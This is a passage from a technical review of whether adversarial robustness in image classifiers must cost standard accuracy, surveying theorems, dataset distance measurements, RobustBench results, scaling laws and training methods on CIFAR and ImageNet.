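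If the most probable label never changes within the budget, the most accurate classifier is also perfectly stable, so any tradeoff was avoidable and SCORE corrects a fault in training. If that label does change, SCORE removes the tradeoff by no longer counting the wrong answers that result. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, the most accurate classifier would have a SCORE of zero, yet it would give the wrong y for more than 99% of attacked inputs.

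### How far robust training moves the boundary

In October 2026, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved how far apart the most accurate and the most robust boundaries can be when the classifier may take any shape. Within any bounded region, and for budgets up to 1, the distance between the two is at most

- C · ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth,
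- C · √ε if it may have corners,

where C depends on the data but not on ε. Examples in the paper indicate that neither rate can be improved. An earlier bound by two of the same researchers was of order ε^(1/(d+2)) in d dimensions. For ε = 0.01 and the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, that expression is 0.9985, which says almost nothing, while √ε is 0.1.

The theorem requires the densities of the two classes to vary smoothly near the boundary and to separate steadily on either side of it. It measures accuracy as a distance, but one can infer the effect on the error rate. Moving the boundary a short distance t changes the predictions for few inputs, and because the two classes are almost equally probable there, the new predictions are wrong only slightly more often than the old ones. The extra error is therefore of order t², and for a smooth boundary the loss of accuracy is of order ε².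 The Gaussian classes of unequal size fit this pattern. Standard accuracy falls by 2.5 points with a budget of 0.5, but by less than 0.05 points with a budget of 0.1.

None of this contradicts the stripes example or Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, because neither involves smooth densities. The labels of the stripes jump from certain −1 to certain +1, and the strong feature in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem takes only two values. We also can't tell from Morris and colleagues' theorem whether a budget of 8/255 is small enough for photographs, because the constant C could be large. With a finite training set, their guarantee needs at least about ε^(−1.5d) examples in d dimensions, which is 10³⁰ for ε = 0.1 and only 20 dimensions.

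Morris and colleagues attribute the tradeoffs in earlier work to classifiers that are too simple. They cite a problem constructed by Nakkiran in which no linear classifier can be both accurate and robust, though a more complex one can. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) likewise argues that stable classifiers need more parameters than fitting the data requires. But Morris and colleagues describe Tsipras and colleagues' result too narrowly, as one about linear classifiers. The proof covers every classifier, so a larger network would not remove the tradeoff.

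### Gaussian mixtures with and without a tradeoff

Another October 2026 paper, Kumano's *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, shows exactly when accuracy must fall as robustness rises for one family of data. The paper studies a simplified transformer that learns a new task from labelled examples in its input, without changing its weights. Every task has two equally common Gaussian classes with means ±μ and the same covariance Σ, but each task rotates the data differently.

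In unrotated coordinates, the most accurate classifier uses the weights Σ⁻¹μ. The most robust one, whose form was already known, uses

(Σ + τI)⁻¹ μ,

where τ is zero without an attack and grows with the ℓ2 budget. The added τ acts like the extra variance in Ilyas and colleagues' theorem, except that it is the same in every direction. In the earlier two-coordinate example, τ comes to about 0.535, which cuts the relative weight of the low-variance coordinate from 20 to 0.56 and gives the 74.3% robust accuracy quoted there as the maximum.

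Let r be the number of different variances among the principal directions in which the class means differ. If r = 1, adding τ rescales all the relevant weights equally, so the same classifier is the most accurate and the most robust. If r is 2 or more, the weights of the most accurate classifier and those of the most robust one point in different directions. Kumano proves that ordinary training then falls short of the best robust accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited tasks and examples. Adversarial training reaches the best robust accuracy in the limit if the transformer has at least r layers, but it loses standard accuracy.

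Robustness also requires more data. To come within the same fixed distance of the best possible error, the transformer needs one labelled example for standard accuracy but on the order of √d for robust accuracy. Kumano also tested ordinary six-layer transformers on pairs of photograph classes absent from training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. Those photographs don't follow the Gaussian model, so the theorem doesn't show that the drop in standard accuracy was unavoidable.

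### Conditions that force a tradeoff

With unlimited data and any classifier, under the usual definition of robust error, the results above make a tradeoff unavoidable in these cases:

- The attacker can give the fragile features the distribution of the other class, and the features out of the attacker's reach predict the label less well than the fragile ones do.
- Two Gaussian classes have the same spread in every direction but different sizes, and the ℓ2 budget is smaller than half the distance between their means.
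- Two Gaussian classes of equal size share a covariance, their means differ along principal directions with different variances, and the budget is again below half the distance between the means.
- Labels are certain, the attacker can turn natural inputs of one class into natural inputs of another, and giving up some of those inputs makes a larger number of others robust.

A tradeoff can also be unavoidable when the classifier is too simple to represent a boundary that is both accurate and robust, or when the training set is too small to locate one. More capacity can remove the first kind of tradeoff, and more data can remove the second.

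## Do real image datasets meet the conditions for a forced tradeoff?

Most of the theorems in the previous section force a tradeoff only when the attacker can make inputs of different classes hard to tell apart. Measurements of common image datasets show that the classes are much further apart than an attacker can move an image, which suggests that some classifier could be both accurate and robust. But the measurements cover only the images in those datasets, and training has so far failed to produce such a classifier for photographs.

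### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, took every image in four datasets and found the nearest training image with a different label. One of the datasets was SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers. All distances are in the ℓ∞ norm, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Closest two training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Closest training pair, in multiples of ε |
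|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

An attacker can turn two images into the same image only if they are at most 2ε apart. Yang and colleagues found no pair that close after they removed a few faulty images, such as pictures that appear twice in Restricted ImageNet, once labeled as a cat and once as a dog. They removed three of the 73,257 images in SVHN.

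They then proved that if any two possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to any perturbation smaller than r. This classifier measures the distance from its input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. A natural cat image is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from every other class. If an attacker moves it by less than r, each of these distances changes by less than r, so the image is still less than r from the cats and more than r from every other class.

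If the CIFAR-10 figure held for all possible images, r would be 0.106 (27/255), more than three times the usual perturbation budget. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification.

### The lowest error an attacker can force

If a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 7 are within 2ε of each other, any classifier gets at least one of them wrong under attack. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* that, for two equally common classes, counting such pairs gives the exact minimum error under attack.

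Their proof uses optimal transport, the theory of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Matching an image of one class with an image of the other costs 0 if the attacker can make the two identical, and 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest possible average cost, then

lowest possible robust error = (1 − C)/2.

Suppose each class has 2,000 images and the best matching contains 500 pairs that the attacker can make identical. Then C = 0.75, and every classifier has a robust error of at least 12.5% on those images.

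Bhagoji and colleagues applied this to 2,000 training images from each of two classes, which on CIFAR-10 were cats and horses. The minimum error stayed at zero for ℓ∞ budgets up to about 0.2 (51/255), while defences had worked only up to 0.1. They also trained networks adversarially with ℓ2 budgets. The gap between the networks' error and the minimum widened as the budget grew, and on CIFAR-10 the training no longer converged beyond a budget of 1.5.

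*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the calculation to more than two classes, where it is not enough to know which pairs of images the attacker can make identical. Suppose there are three equally common images, each from a different class. If the attacker can make any two of them identical, but never all three, a classifier can be right half the time by guessing between the two possible classes. If the attacker can make all three identical, the best possible accuracy falls to a third.

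At an ℓ2 budget of 3, CIFAR-10 had about 3 million confusable triples and 10 million confusable groups of four, but including these larger groups did not change the computed bound. On planes, birds and ships, a network trained with TRADES had an error of about 60% at a budget where the minimum possible error was near zero, and larger networks reduced the error only slightly.

### What a finite sample can hide

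Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove a classifier could be perfectly accurate and robust on unseen images. They expect close pairs of images from different classes to be rare, since they found none in the test sets. But in high dimensions, almost any two samples are far apart, even when their distributions overlap heavily.

Tsipras and colleagues' model shows how misleading this can be. In the version from the previous section, a budget of 0.2 makes a tradeoff unavoidable. A sample of 50,000 examples from it would contain about 625 million pairs from different classes, but two examples are close only if all of their features nearly agree. By a rough calculation, the closest pair would still be about 3.3 apart, or 16 times the budget. The sample would pass Yang and colleagues' test more easily than CIFAR-10 does, and the transport bound would be zero, even though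 no classifier for this model can have a robust error below 5%.

Yang and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply to images, because the theorem's classes overlap and image classes are separated. The calculation shows that a sample cannot establish this difference. The distance between two images includes differences in pose, lighting, background and other features, most of which have nothing to do with the class. The measured distance between classes also depends on how many images one compares. The zero bound up to 0.2 means that the closest cat and horse in Bhagoji and colleagues' 4,000 images were about 0.4 apart. In the full CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images from different classes were only 0.212 apart.

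Yang and colleagues also trained networks with access to the test images. These networks reached 100% standard accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 10-step PGD attack. This shows that an ordinary network can represent a function that is accurate and robust on those images, but the function may not work on new ones because the networks were trained with access to the test set.

A sample with many close pairs of differently labeled images could demonstrate a forced tradeoff, but these datasets do not contain many such pairs. They therefore provide no evidence that a tradeoff is forced, though they cannot rule one out either.

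### Too little data

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, training might not find it, because robustness takes more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that it does for two Gaussian classes with opposite means. Suppose that an input has 10,000 values, that the mean of each value is +1 or −1 depending on the class, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner with one labelled example can classify a new input by checking whether it is closer to that example or to its negative. Each value is only weak evidence of the class, but using all 10,000 together gives more than 99.9% accuracy.

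The template, however, is mostly noise. An attacker who knows it can push every value of a new input against it, and a budget of 0.25 is enough to lower accuracy to about half. Averaging four examples halves the noise and raises robust accuracy above 99.9%.

In general, with d dimensions and noise of the order of d^(1/4), one example is enough for standard accuracy. The number that robust accuracy requires lies between

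c · ε²√d / log d and c′ · ε²√d,

where c and c′ are constants. The lower limit applies to every learning method. In the example, the same classifier is best with and without an attack, so more data removes the problem completely.

The number of examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data as well as its dimension. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all exactly +1 or −1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any ℓ∞ attack with a budget below 1, so one example is again enough for both standard and robust accuracy. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training digits a network needed to become robust. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

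The gap can be far larger than √d. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a problem with a tiny feature that always determines the label, like the corner pixel in the earlier example. The remaining values, each +1 or −1, also determine the label, but only through an arbitrary table. For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 of these values, so the table has about 4.2 million entries and the examples cover at most 1.2% of them. A classifier that uses the tiny feature has perfect standard accuracy. One that stored the whole table would be perfectly robust, but no learning method can do much better than guessing on entries missing from its training data.

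Prach and Lampert looked for the same pattern in CIFAR-10. They ranked the directions in which the images vary, from most to least variance, and trained ordinary networks on images that kept only some of them:

| Directions kept, out of 3,072 | Share of the variance | Standard test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All but the first 512 | 2% | 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |
| First 16 and all after the first 512 | about 74% | 86% |

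Directions with almost no variance carry a lot of information about the class, but an attacker can easily overwrite them. The first 16 directions have enough variance to resist an attack, and a network can use them to fit the training images almost perfectly, but it generalizes poorly to new ones. With the combination in the last row, robust accuracy on test images was only 35%. This result, obtained without attacks or relabelled images, supports the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that ordinary networks use fragile features of the data.

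Prach and Lampert measured robustness using networks whose output cannot change faster than their input, which guarantees a minimum robust accuracy. For small ℓ2 perturbations of up to 36/255, doubling the CIFAR-10 training set while holding total computation constant raised this guaranteed accuracy by about 5 points. Increasing computation alone helped less. They conclude that the amount of data is the main limit on robustness.

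The gap between training and test results supports the same conclusion. Adversarial training gave Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network about 93% robust accuracy on training images, but only 43.5% on test images. They tried to narrow the gap with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. With the strongest version of TRADES, dropout shrank the gap from 42.7 to 26.5 points, mostly because robust accuracy on training images fell by about 12 points. Robust accuracy on test images rose by less than 4 points. Dropout did not help the original form of adversarial training.

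### How correct extra examples can raise the error

A shortage of data explains why robust accuracy is low, but it doesn't by itself explain why robust training lowers standard accuracy. Adversarial training adds altered images with correct labels. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which adding correctly labeled data lowers standard accuracy.

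The task is to predict a number that is a weighted sum of three inputs. The learner chooses the smallest weights that fit its examples exactly. Suppose the first input has a true weight of 1 and a variance of 1, and the second has a true weight of 0 and a variance of 9.

1. The learner first sees only the example (0, 0, 1). This fixes the third weight and leaves the other two at 0. The first weight is wrong by 1, so the average squared error is 1² × 1 = 1.
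2. Now add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, 1. The first two weights must add up to 1, and the smallest choice is 0.5 for each.
3. Both weights are now wrong by 0.5. The average squared error is 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 9 = 2.5.

The new example is correct, but the learner gives equal weight to two inputs, and the mistaken weight on the second adds a lot of error because that input varies so much. If the variances were equal, the error would have fallen from 1 to 0.5. It would fall to zero if there were enough examples to determine all the weights.

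This tradeoff comes from too few examples together with a preference for small weights, since the true rule makes no errors with or without perturbations. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the difference in error on unperturbed images between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the labelled training set grew. Stutz and colleagues' results with growing training sets also suggest that more data can reduce the loss of accuracy.

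The proposed remedy, robust self-training, uses unlabelled examples. An ordinary model first labels them, and a second model is then trained to fit the original examples and their perturbations while staying close to the first model's answers on the unlabelled ones. In the example, the second input varies a lot across the unlabelled data, so changing its weight would change many answers. The weights that fit both labelled examples while staying closest to the first model are 0.9 and 0.1, and the error falls to 0.1.

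Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training reaches the best possible robust error without raising the standard error, though their proof covers only linear problems without noise. On CIFAR-10, the method improved both standard and robust accuracy compared with adversarial training alone. It relies on an initial model labelling the new images well.

Unlabelled data can help because part of robustness does not depend on labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split robust error much as TRADES does and use unlabelled examples for the part that measures stability. They show that with enough unlabelled examples, robust learning in Schmidt and colleagues' setting becomes almost as easy as ordinary learning.

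More data does not always narrow the difference between robust and ordinary models. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that a larger training set can widen it, and finds that for some Gaussian data, a robust linear classifier's test loss increases as the training set grows. These are special cases, but they mean we can't assume the CIFAR-10 trend would continue with unlimited data.

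### Too simple a model

Robust training could also fail because the network cannot represent the right boundary. In Nakkiran's problem from the previous section, every linear classifier obeys a bound that Morris and colleagues quote as

robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1,

for some γ above zero. If γ were 0.5, a linear classifier with a standard error of 1% would have a robust error of at least 90%. Since more complex classifiers can escape the bound, Nakkiran suggested that robustness conflicts with simplicity instead of accuracy.

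Bubeck and Sellke proposed a more general version in 2021. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n examples with partly random labels more closely than any true rule could. If the data have d dimensions, the network's output must change at a rate of at least about √(nd/p) somewhere. Keeping this rate low takes about nd parameters, whereas n can be enough to fit the examples. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. The result applies to networks that fit noise in the labels, and even a large network can be fragile because the rate is only a lower limit.

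Experiments suggest that network size is not the main obstacle at current dataset sizes. Prach and Lampert trained one of their constrained networks to classify nearly all CIFAR-10 training images correctly with a guarantee against ℓ2 perturbations of length 1, twice the budget that Ilyas and colleagues used. They also built one design that reached either 93.2% standard accuracy or 61.7% guaranteed robust accuracy on test images, depending only on the training loss. The design could therefore generalise well, but not while also being highly robust. Prach and Lampert expect larger networks to become useful once there is far more data.

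Dai and colleagues' results are a partial exception, because at larger ℓ2 budgets robust training did not fit even the training images as well as the bound allows. They could not tell whether the networks or the optimisation caused this.

### Which features training learns first

Ordinary training might also produce a fragile solution when a robust one is available. Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, study images made of many small patches. A few patches contain a strong feature of the class, such as a cat's ear, and many others contain a weak one that looks like noise. The attacker can change the image enough to erase the weak feature but not the strong one.

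A network can have almost no standard error using only the strong features or only the weak ones. Under attack, a network that uses only the strong features still has almost no error, but one that uses only the weak features fails. Li and Li prove that a small network mainly learns the weak features under ordinary training. Under adversarial training, the attack suppresses the weak features at each step, so the network learns the strong ones instead.

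The order in which the network learns the features depends on how quickly each feature's weights grow from small random starting values. In Li and Li's network, a feature's initial growth depends on the sum of its cubed strengths over all patches. If the strong feature is 10 times as strong as the weak one, the weak one has to appear in more than 1,000 times as many patches to grow faster. This condition is hard to meet in small photographs, since a CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels. Li and Li chose this form of the assumption partly to simplify the mathematics, and a different network might need a less extreme ratio.

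Their theorem explains why a network can end up fragile even though the data doesn't force it to, but not why adversarial training lowers accuracy on real photographs, because the robust network in their model loses almost no accuracy.

### People as proof that both are possible

Researchers often point to human vision as evidence that one classifier can be both accurate and robust. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that this follows by definition, because researchers choose perturbation budgets so small that people do not notice the changes. Prach and Lampert argue similarly and add that people supply the labels that count as correct.

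The evidence that people resist adversarial perturbations is limited. Attackers can't compute a person's gradient as they can a network's, so nobody has tested people with attacks designed for them. Experiments with perturbations made for networks suggest that people are not completely immune. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues changed the pixels in pictures by up to 32/255 of their range to fool many networks at once, and showed the pictures to people for less than a tenth of a second. People made more mistakes on these pictures than on pictures with the same perturbation flipped upside down, so the pattern of the perturbation mattered as well as its size.

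Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in a 2023 study. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even though neither showed a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2/255. But people can have a slight preference in a forced choice without mistaking a vase for a cat, and the studies do not show that small perturbations make people misidentify clear photographs they have time to look at.

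They do suggest that some of the patterns networks use also affect human vision, which fits Springer and colleagues' proposal that fragile features are often small parts of visible ones.

In 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best robust network, and estimated that human robust accuracy would level off at about 90%. They attributed the remaining 10% to images that no longer showed their original class. An attack on a robust network has to change features that the network shares with people, so it is more likely to change what a person sees.

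The study was small, so the 90% figure is only approximate. If it is roughly right, perfect robust accuracy at the usual budget is the wrong target for CIFAR-10, because some of the "errors" are reasonable answers to changed pictures. It also shows that the distances between classes are a poor guide to how small a change can alter what a picture looks like. No CIFAR-10 test image is within 0.22 of a training image of another class, yet a change of 0.031 can sometimes make a picture stop looking like its original class.

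A classifier could match people on both natural and altered images, so a 90% ceiling on robust accuracy does not by itself imply a tradeoff. Current networks are well short of that ceiling. Prach and Lampert cite an estimate by Bartoldson and colleagues that reaching human performance with current methods would take far more computation than training a large language model.

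## How large is the accuracy cost of robustness in trained models?

The best adversarially trained networks now classify natural CIFAR-10 images about as accurately as a typical ordinary network, but still much less accurately than the best ordinary networks. The accuracy lost to robustness therefore depends a good deal on which ordinary network is used for comparison. Attacks within the usual limit on perturbation size still fool the best adversarially trained networks on about a quarter of the images.

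### The current figures

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) is a public leaderboard that tests published models with AutoAttack at fixed perturbation budgets. If someone finds a stronger attack on a model, the leaderboard ranks that model by the lower robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 entry has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to it, and the lower figure puts it in second place.

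Some of the highest published results are not on the leaderboard. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports better results than the leaderboard's top models on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes and a tenth as many images per class. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a billion-parameter network that beat the earlier ImageNet record by more than 11 points.

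| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Year | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary wide network | – | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | RobustBench leader, April 2026 | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | RobustBench leader, April 2026 | 2023 | 75.22% | 42.67% |
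| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 2025 | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Earlier record | 2023 | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Mądry and colleagues' network is 7.6 points below the ordinary network in the first row on standard accuracy, and the 2024 leader is 1.1 points below it, while the 2025 transformer is a point above it. But much more accurate ordinary networks exist. In 2020 Foret and colleagues reported 99.7% on CIFAR-10 and 96.1% on CIFAR-100, and in 2022 Yu and colleagues reported 91.0% on ImageNet. The most robust networks are below these results by about 4 points on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100 and 7 on ImageNet. Those ordinary networks had first trained on very large outside datasets, so this comparison overstates how much accuracy is lost to robustness on CIFAR.

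Comparing networks of the same design is fairer. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network of the same design as the ordinary one in the table has 67.31% robust accuracy and 92.44% standard accuracy, 2.3 points below the ordinary network's standard accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the gap is about 8 points. The robust networks trained on millions of extra generated images and the ordinary ones did not, so adversarial training probably lowers standard accuracy by more than these gaps.

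### Where the improvement came from

Better training methods alone raised robust accuracy much more than standard accuracy. A 2022 entry on RobustBench uses the same design as Mądry and colleagues' network and only the original 50,000 training images. Its robust accuracy is 57.81%, almost 14 points higher than their network's, but its standard accuracy is 88.71%, only 1.6 points higher.

Most of the improvement in standard accuracy came with additional training images, which researchers usually generate with a diffusion model. Wu and colleagues measured the effect on a medium-sized vision transformer. Trained on the original images alone, it had 77.16% standard accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When nine tenths of the training images were generated, standard accuracy rose to 94.40% and robust accuracy to 73.77%. The gain would be smaller for the wide networks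 that long dominated CIFAR-10, because they need less data than transformers.

The diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. Those images therefore contained enough information to train a much better robust classifier, but adversarial training on them directly did not produce one. This supports the explanation that the accuracy loss comes from a shortage of training data, and it is evidence against the idea that robustness at this level requires giving up 17 points of accuracy.

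The results that Wu and colleagues collected also allow several closer comparisons on CIFAR-10. An epoch is the usual unit of training length:

| Change | Kept the same | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million images from a better generator instead of 100 million from an older one | Large wide network, 2,000 epochs | 88.74% → 93.25% | 66.11% → 70.69% |
| Medium transformer instead of the large wide network | 50 million images, 2,000 epochs | 93.25% → 94.35% | 70.69% → 71.31% |
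| Large transformer instead of the medium one | 50 million images, 2,000 epochs | 94.35% → 94.75% | 71.31% → 72.17% |
| 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000 | Large transformer, 50 million images | 94.75% → 95.76% | 72.17% → 74.97% |

The quality of the generated images mattered more than their number, although the training recipes in the first row also differed in smaller ways. Every change raised both kinds of accuracy.

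On ImageNet, a larger network improved robustness only when there was enough data. Wang and colleagues increased a transformer from large to huge and measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD. With the usual 1.3 million training images, robust accuracy rose only from 54.7% to 54.9%. With ten times as many images and longer training, the same increase in size raised it from 58.3% to 60.5%. Prach and Lampert had expected larger networks to become useful with more data. Switching to the larger image collection without training longer raised standard accuracy by 1.0 point and robust accuracy by 1.4.

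Their largest networks trained on more than a billion captioned images from the web. The best one trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, but it also resisted another kind of perturbation, with 70.4% robust accuracy against an ℓ2 attack, compared with 56.2% for the previous best.

More data may also change how strongly the two aims conflict within one training method. When Pang and colleagues lowered the weight on stability in TRADES from 6 to 2, standard accuracy rose but robust accuracy fell. Wu and colleagues varied the same weight using 50 million generated images:

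| Weight on stability | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 93.07% | 70.69% |
| 5 | 93.39% | 70.98% |
| 4 | 94.07% | 71.06% |
| 3 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| 2 | 95.21% | 71.22% |

Lowering the weight on the robustness term from 6 to 3 improved both accuracy and robustness. A tradeoff must appear at some lower weight, because a weight of zero is ordinary training, which gives no robustness.

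### Scaling laws and what came after them

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who trained the 2024 CIFAR-10 leader, fitted formulas that predict robustness from the size of the network, the amount of training data and the quality of the generated images. They found that earlier record-holding networks had used computation inefficiently. By balancing these factors better, they beat the previous record with 20% less computation for training and 70% less for classifying an image. They trained their best network on 300 million generated images.

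The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off at about 90%, close to the researchers' estimate for people. They considered it impractical to far exceed their own record by scaling up alone.

Wu and colleagues beat that record by 1.26 points with a smaller network and a sixth as many distinct images, which were also slightly less realistic. Their result is consistent with the scaling laws, which described wide networks, because a different design can start from a higher level and still improve slowly. Their results also suggest slow improvement. Training the large transformer five times as long added 2.8 points, or about 1.2 points per doubling. At that rate, going from 75% to 90% would take more than 12 doublings, or over 5,000 times as much training. The medium transformer gained about 0.8 points per doubling.

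On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues saw no sign of robust accuracy levelling off, even after showing a network more than five billion training samples. But robust accuracy was still at about 70%, so we can infer little from their results about where a ceiling might be.

### Changing the training loss

Some researchers try to reduce the drop in accuracy without more data, by changing the loss function used in adversarial training. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that the usual loss makes a network too insensitive to perturbations. They found that an attack on an adversarially trained network moved the class scores less on images where it succeeded than on images where it failed. They conclude that the network had already learned to be insensitive to those perturbations, and that its decision boundary was in the wrong place. A simpler possible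 explanation is that a small change in the scores is enough to change the answer on an image the network barely classifies correctly.

Their method adds a penalty that makes the scores change steadily between the natural image x and the adversarial image x′. If z(x) denotes the scores, the penalty is lowest when

z( (x + x′)/2 ) = ( z(x) + z(x′) )/2,

so that the image halfway between the two gets scores halfway between theirs.

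Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied training images close to the decision boundary, defined as those the model misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Weakening the attack on these images during training hardly affected robustness, and a suitable weak attack raised standard accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images reduced robustness considerably. Their method therefore uses a smaller perturbation for images near the boundary, along with a penalty similar to Wang and Liu's.

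Both groups added their methods to ReBAT, an existing form of adversarial training that averages the network's weights over time. With a small ResNet and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, they report:

| Method | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBAT | 82.09% | 50.72% | 56.13% | 27.60% |
| With the 2025 method | 82.63% | 51.00% | 56.84% | 27.68% |
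| With the 2026 method | 82.76% | 51.65% | 56.92% | 28.08% |

These methods improve both measures, so they do more than trade one kind of accuracy for the other, but every gain is below one point. The 2026 paper also lists the 2025 method at 82.27% and 50.75% on CIFAR-10, and with these figures, much of that method's improvement over ReBAT disappears. Wang and Liu report a larger gain for a wide network, whose standard accuracy rose from 85.25% to 86.76% with almost no change in robustness.

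The improvement also depends on which loss the new penalty is added to. When Wang and Liu added theirs to MART, a loss that emphasises misclassified images, robust accuracy rose by 0.3 points but standard accuracy fell by 2.5. Wang, Ye and colleagues tested a variant of their method that builds on MART. On a wide network, it gained 0.3 points of robust accuracy over their basic version but lost 4.7 points of standard accuracy, so it traded standard accuracy for robustness rather than improving the tradeoff. Neither group's main comparisons used generated images, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain once a shortage of data was no longer the main problem.

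### Mixing an ordinary classifier with a robust one

Another approach leaves both kinds of training alone and combines two finished networks. If S(c) and R(c) are the probabilities that an ordinary and a robust network give to class c, the mixed classifier uses

(1 − α) · S(c) + α · R(c),

where α is the robust network's share of the vote. This works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. An ordinary network is usually very confident either way.

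Suppose α = 0.8. On a natural picture of a cat, the robust network gives 40% to "frog" and 35% to "cat", while the ordinary network gives 99% to "cat". The mixture gives "cat" about 0.48 and "frog" about 0.32, so the ordinary network corrects the robust network's mistake. On an attacked picture of another cat, the robust network gives 60% to "cat" and 20% to "dog", while the ordinary network gives 100% to "dog". The mixture gives "cat" 0.48 and "dog" 0.36, so it keeps the robust network's correct answer.

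In general, a fooled ordinary network can add at most 1 − α to a wrong class. The mixture is therefore safe from attack whenever the robust network's lead for the right class stays above

(1 − α)/α,

which is 0.25 in this example. When the lead is smaller, a fully confident ordinary network decides the answer. The method gains accuracy on natural images where the robust network is narrowly wrong, and it loses robustness on attacked images where the robust network is narrowly right.

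Simply averaging the two networks' outputs is risky because the networks differ in confidence. Salvatore and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, robust networks typically assign the right class a probability of 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often assign it 95% or more. MixedNUTS therefore reshapes the robust network's scores before mixing, so that large gaps between the top score and the others grow more than small gaps. Adaptive smoothing, an earlier method from the same group, adds a third network that adjusts α for each image.

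On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists these results, with a robust network of the kind that both mixtures contain in the first row:

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust network alone | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% |

Adaptive smoothing gains 10 points of standard accuracy and loses about 4 points of robust accuracy. MixedNUTS gains nearly 8 points and loses less than one. These are good trades, but both methods still give up some robustness. In the earlier example of blurred cats and dogs, a mixture would behave like the classifier that uses the corner pixel only for blurred pictures, so an attacker could still fool it on every blurred picture.

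A single network can also outperform the mixtures. On CIFAR-10, the two mixtures reach about 95.2% standard accuracy, with 68.06% and 69.71% robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues' transformer is better on both measures. On CIFAR-100, its standard accuracy is slightly lower than MixedNUTS's, but its robust accuracy is more than 2 points higher.

### What a shrinking gap can establish

One trained network has 95.76% standard accuracy and close to 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so no theorem that correctly describes those images can rule out that combination. Results like this have already disproved the idea that moderate robustness at 8/255 must lower standard accuracy by 7 or 8 points.

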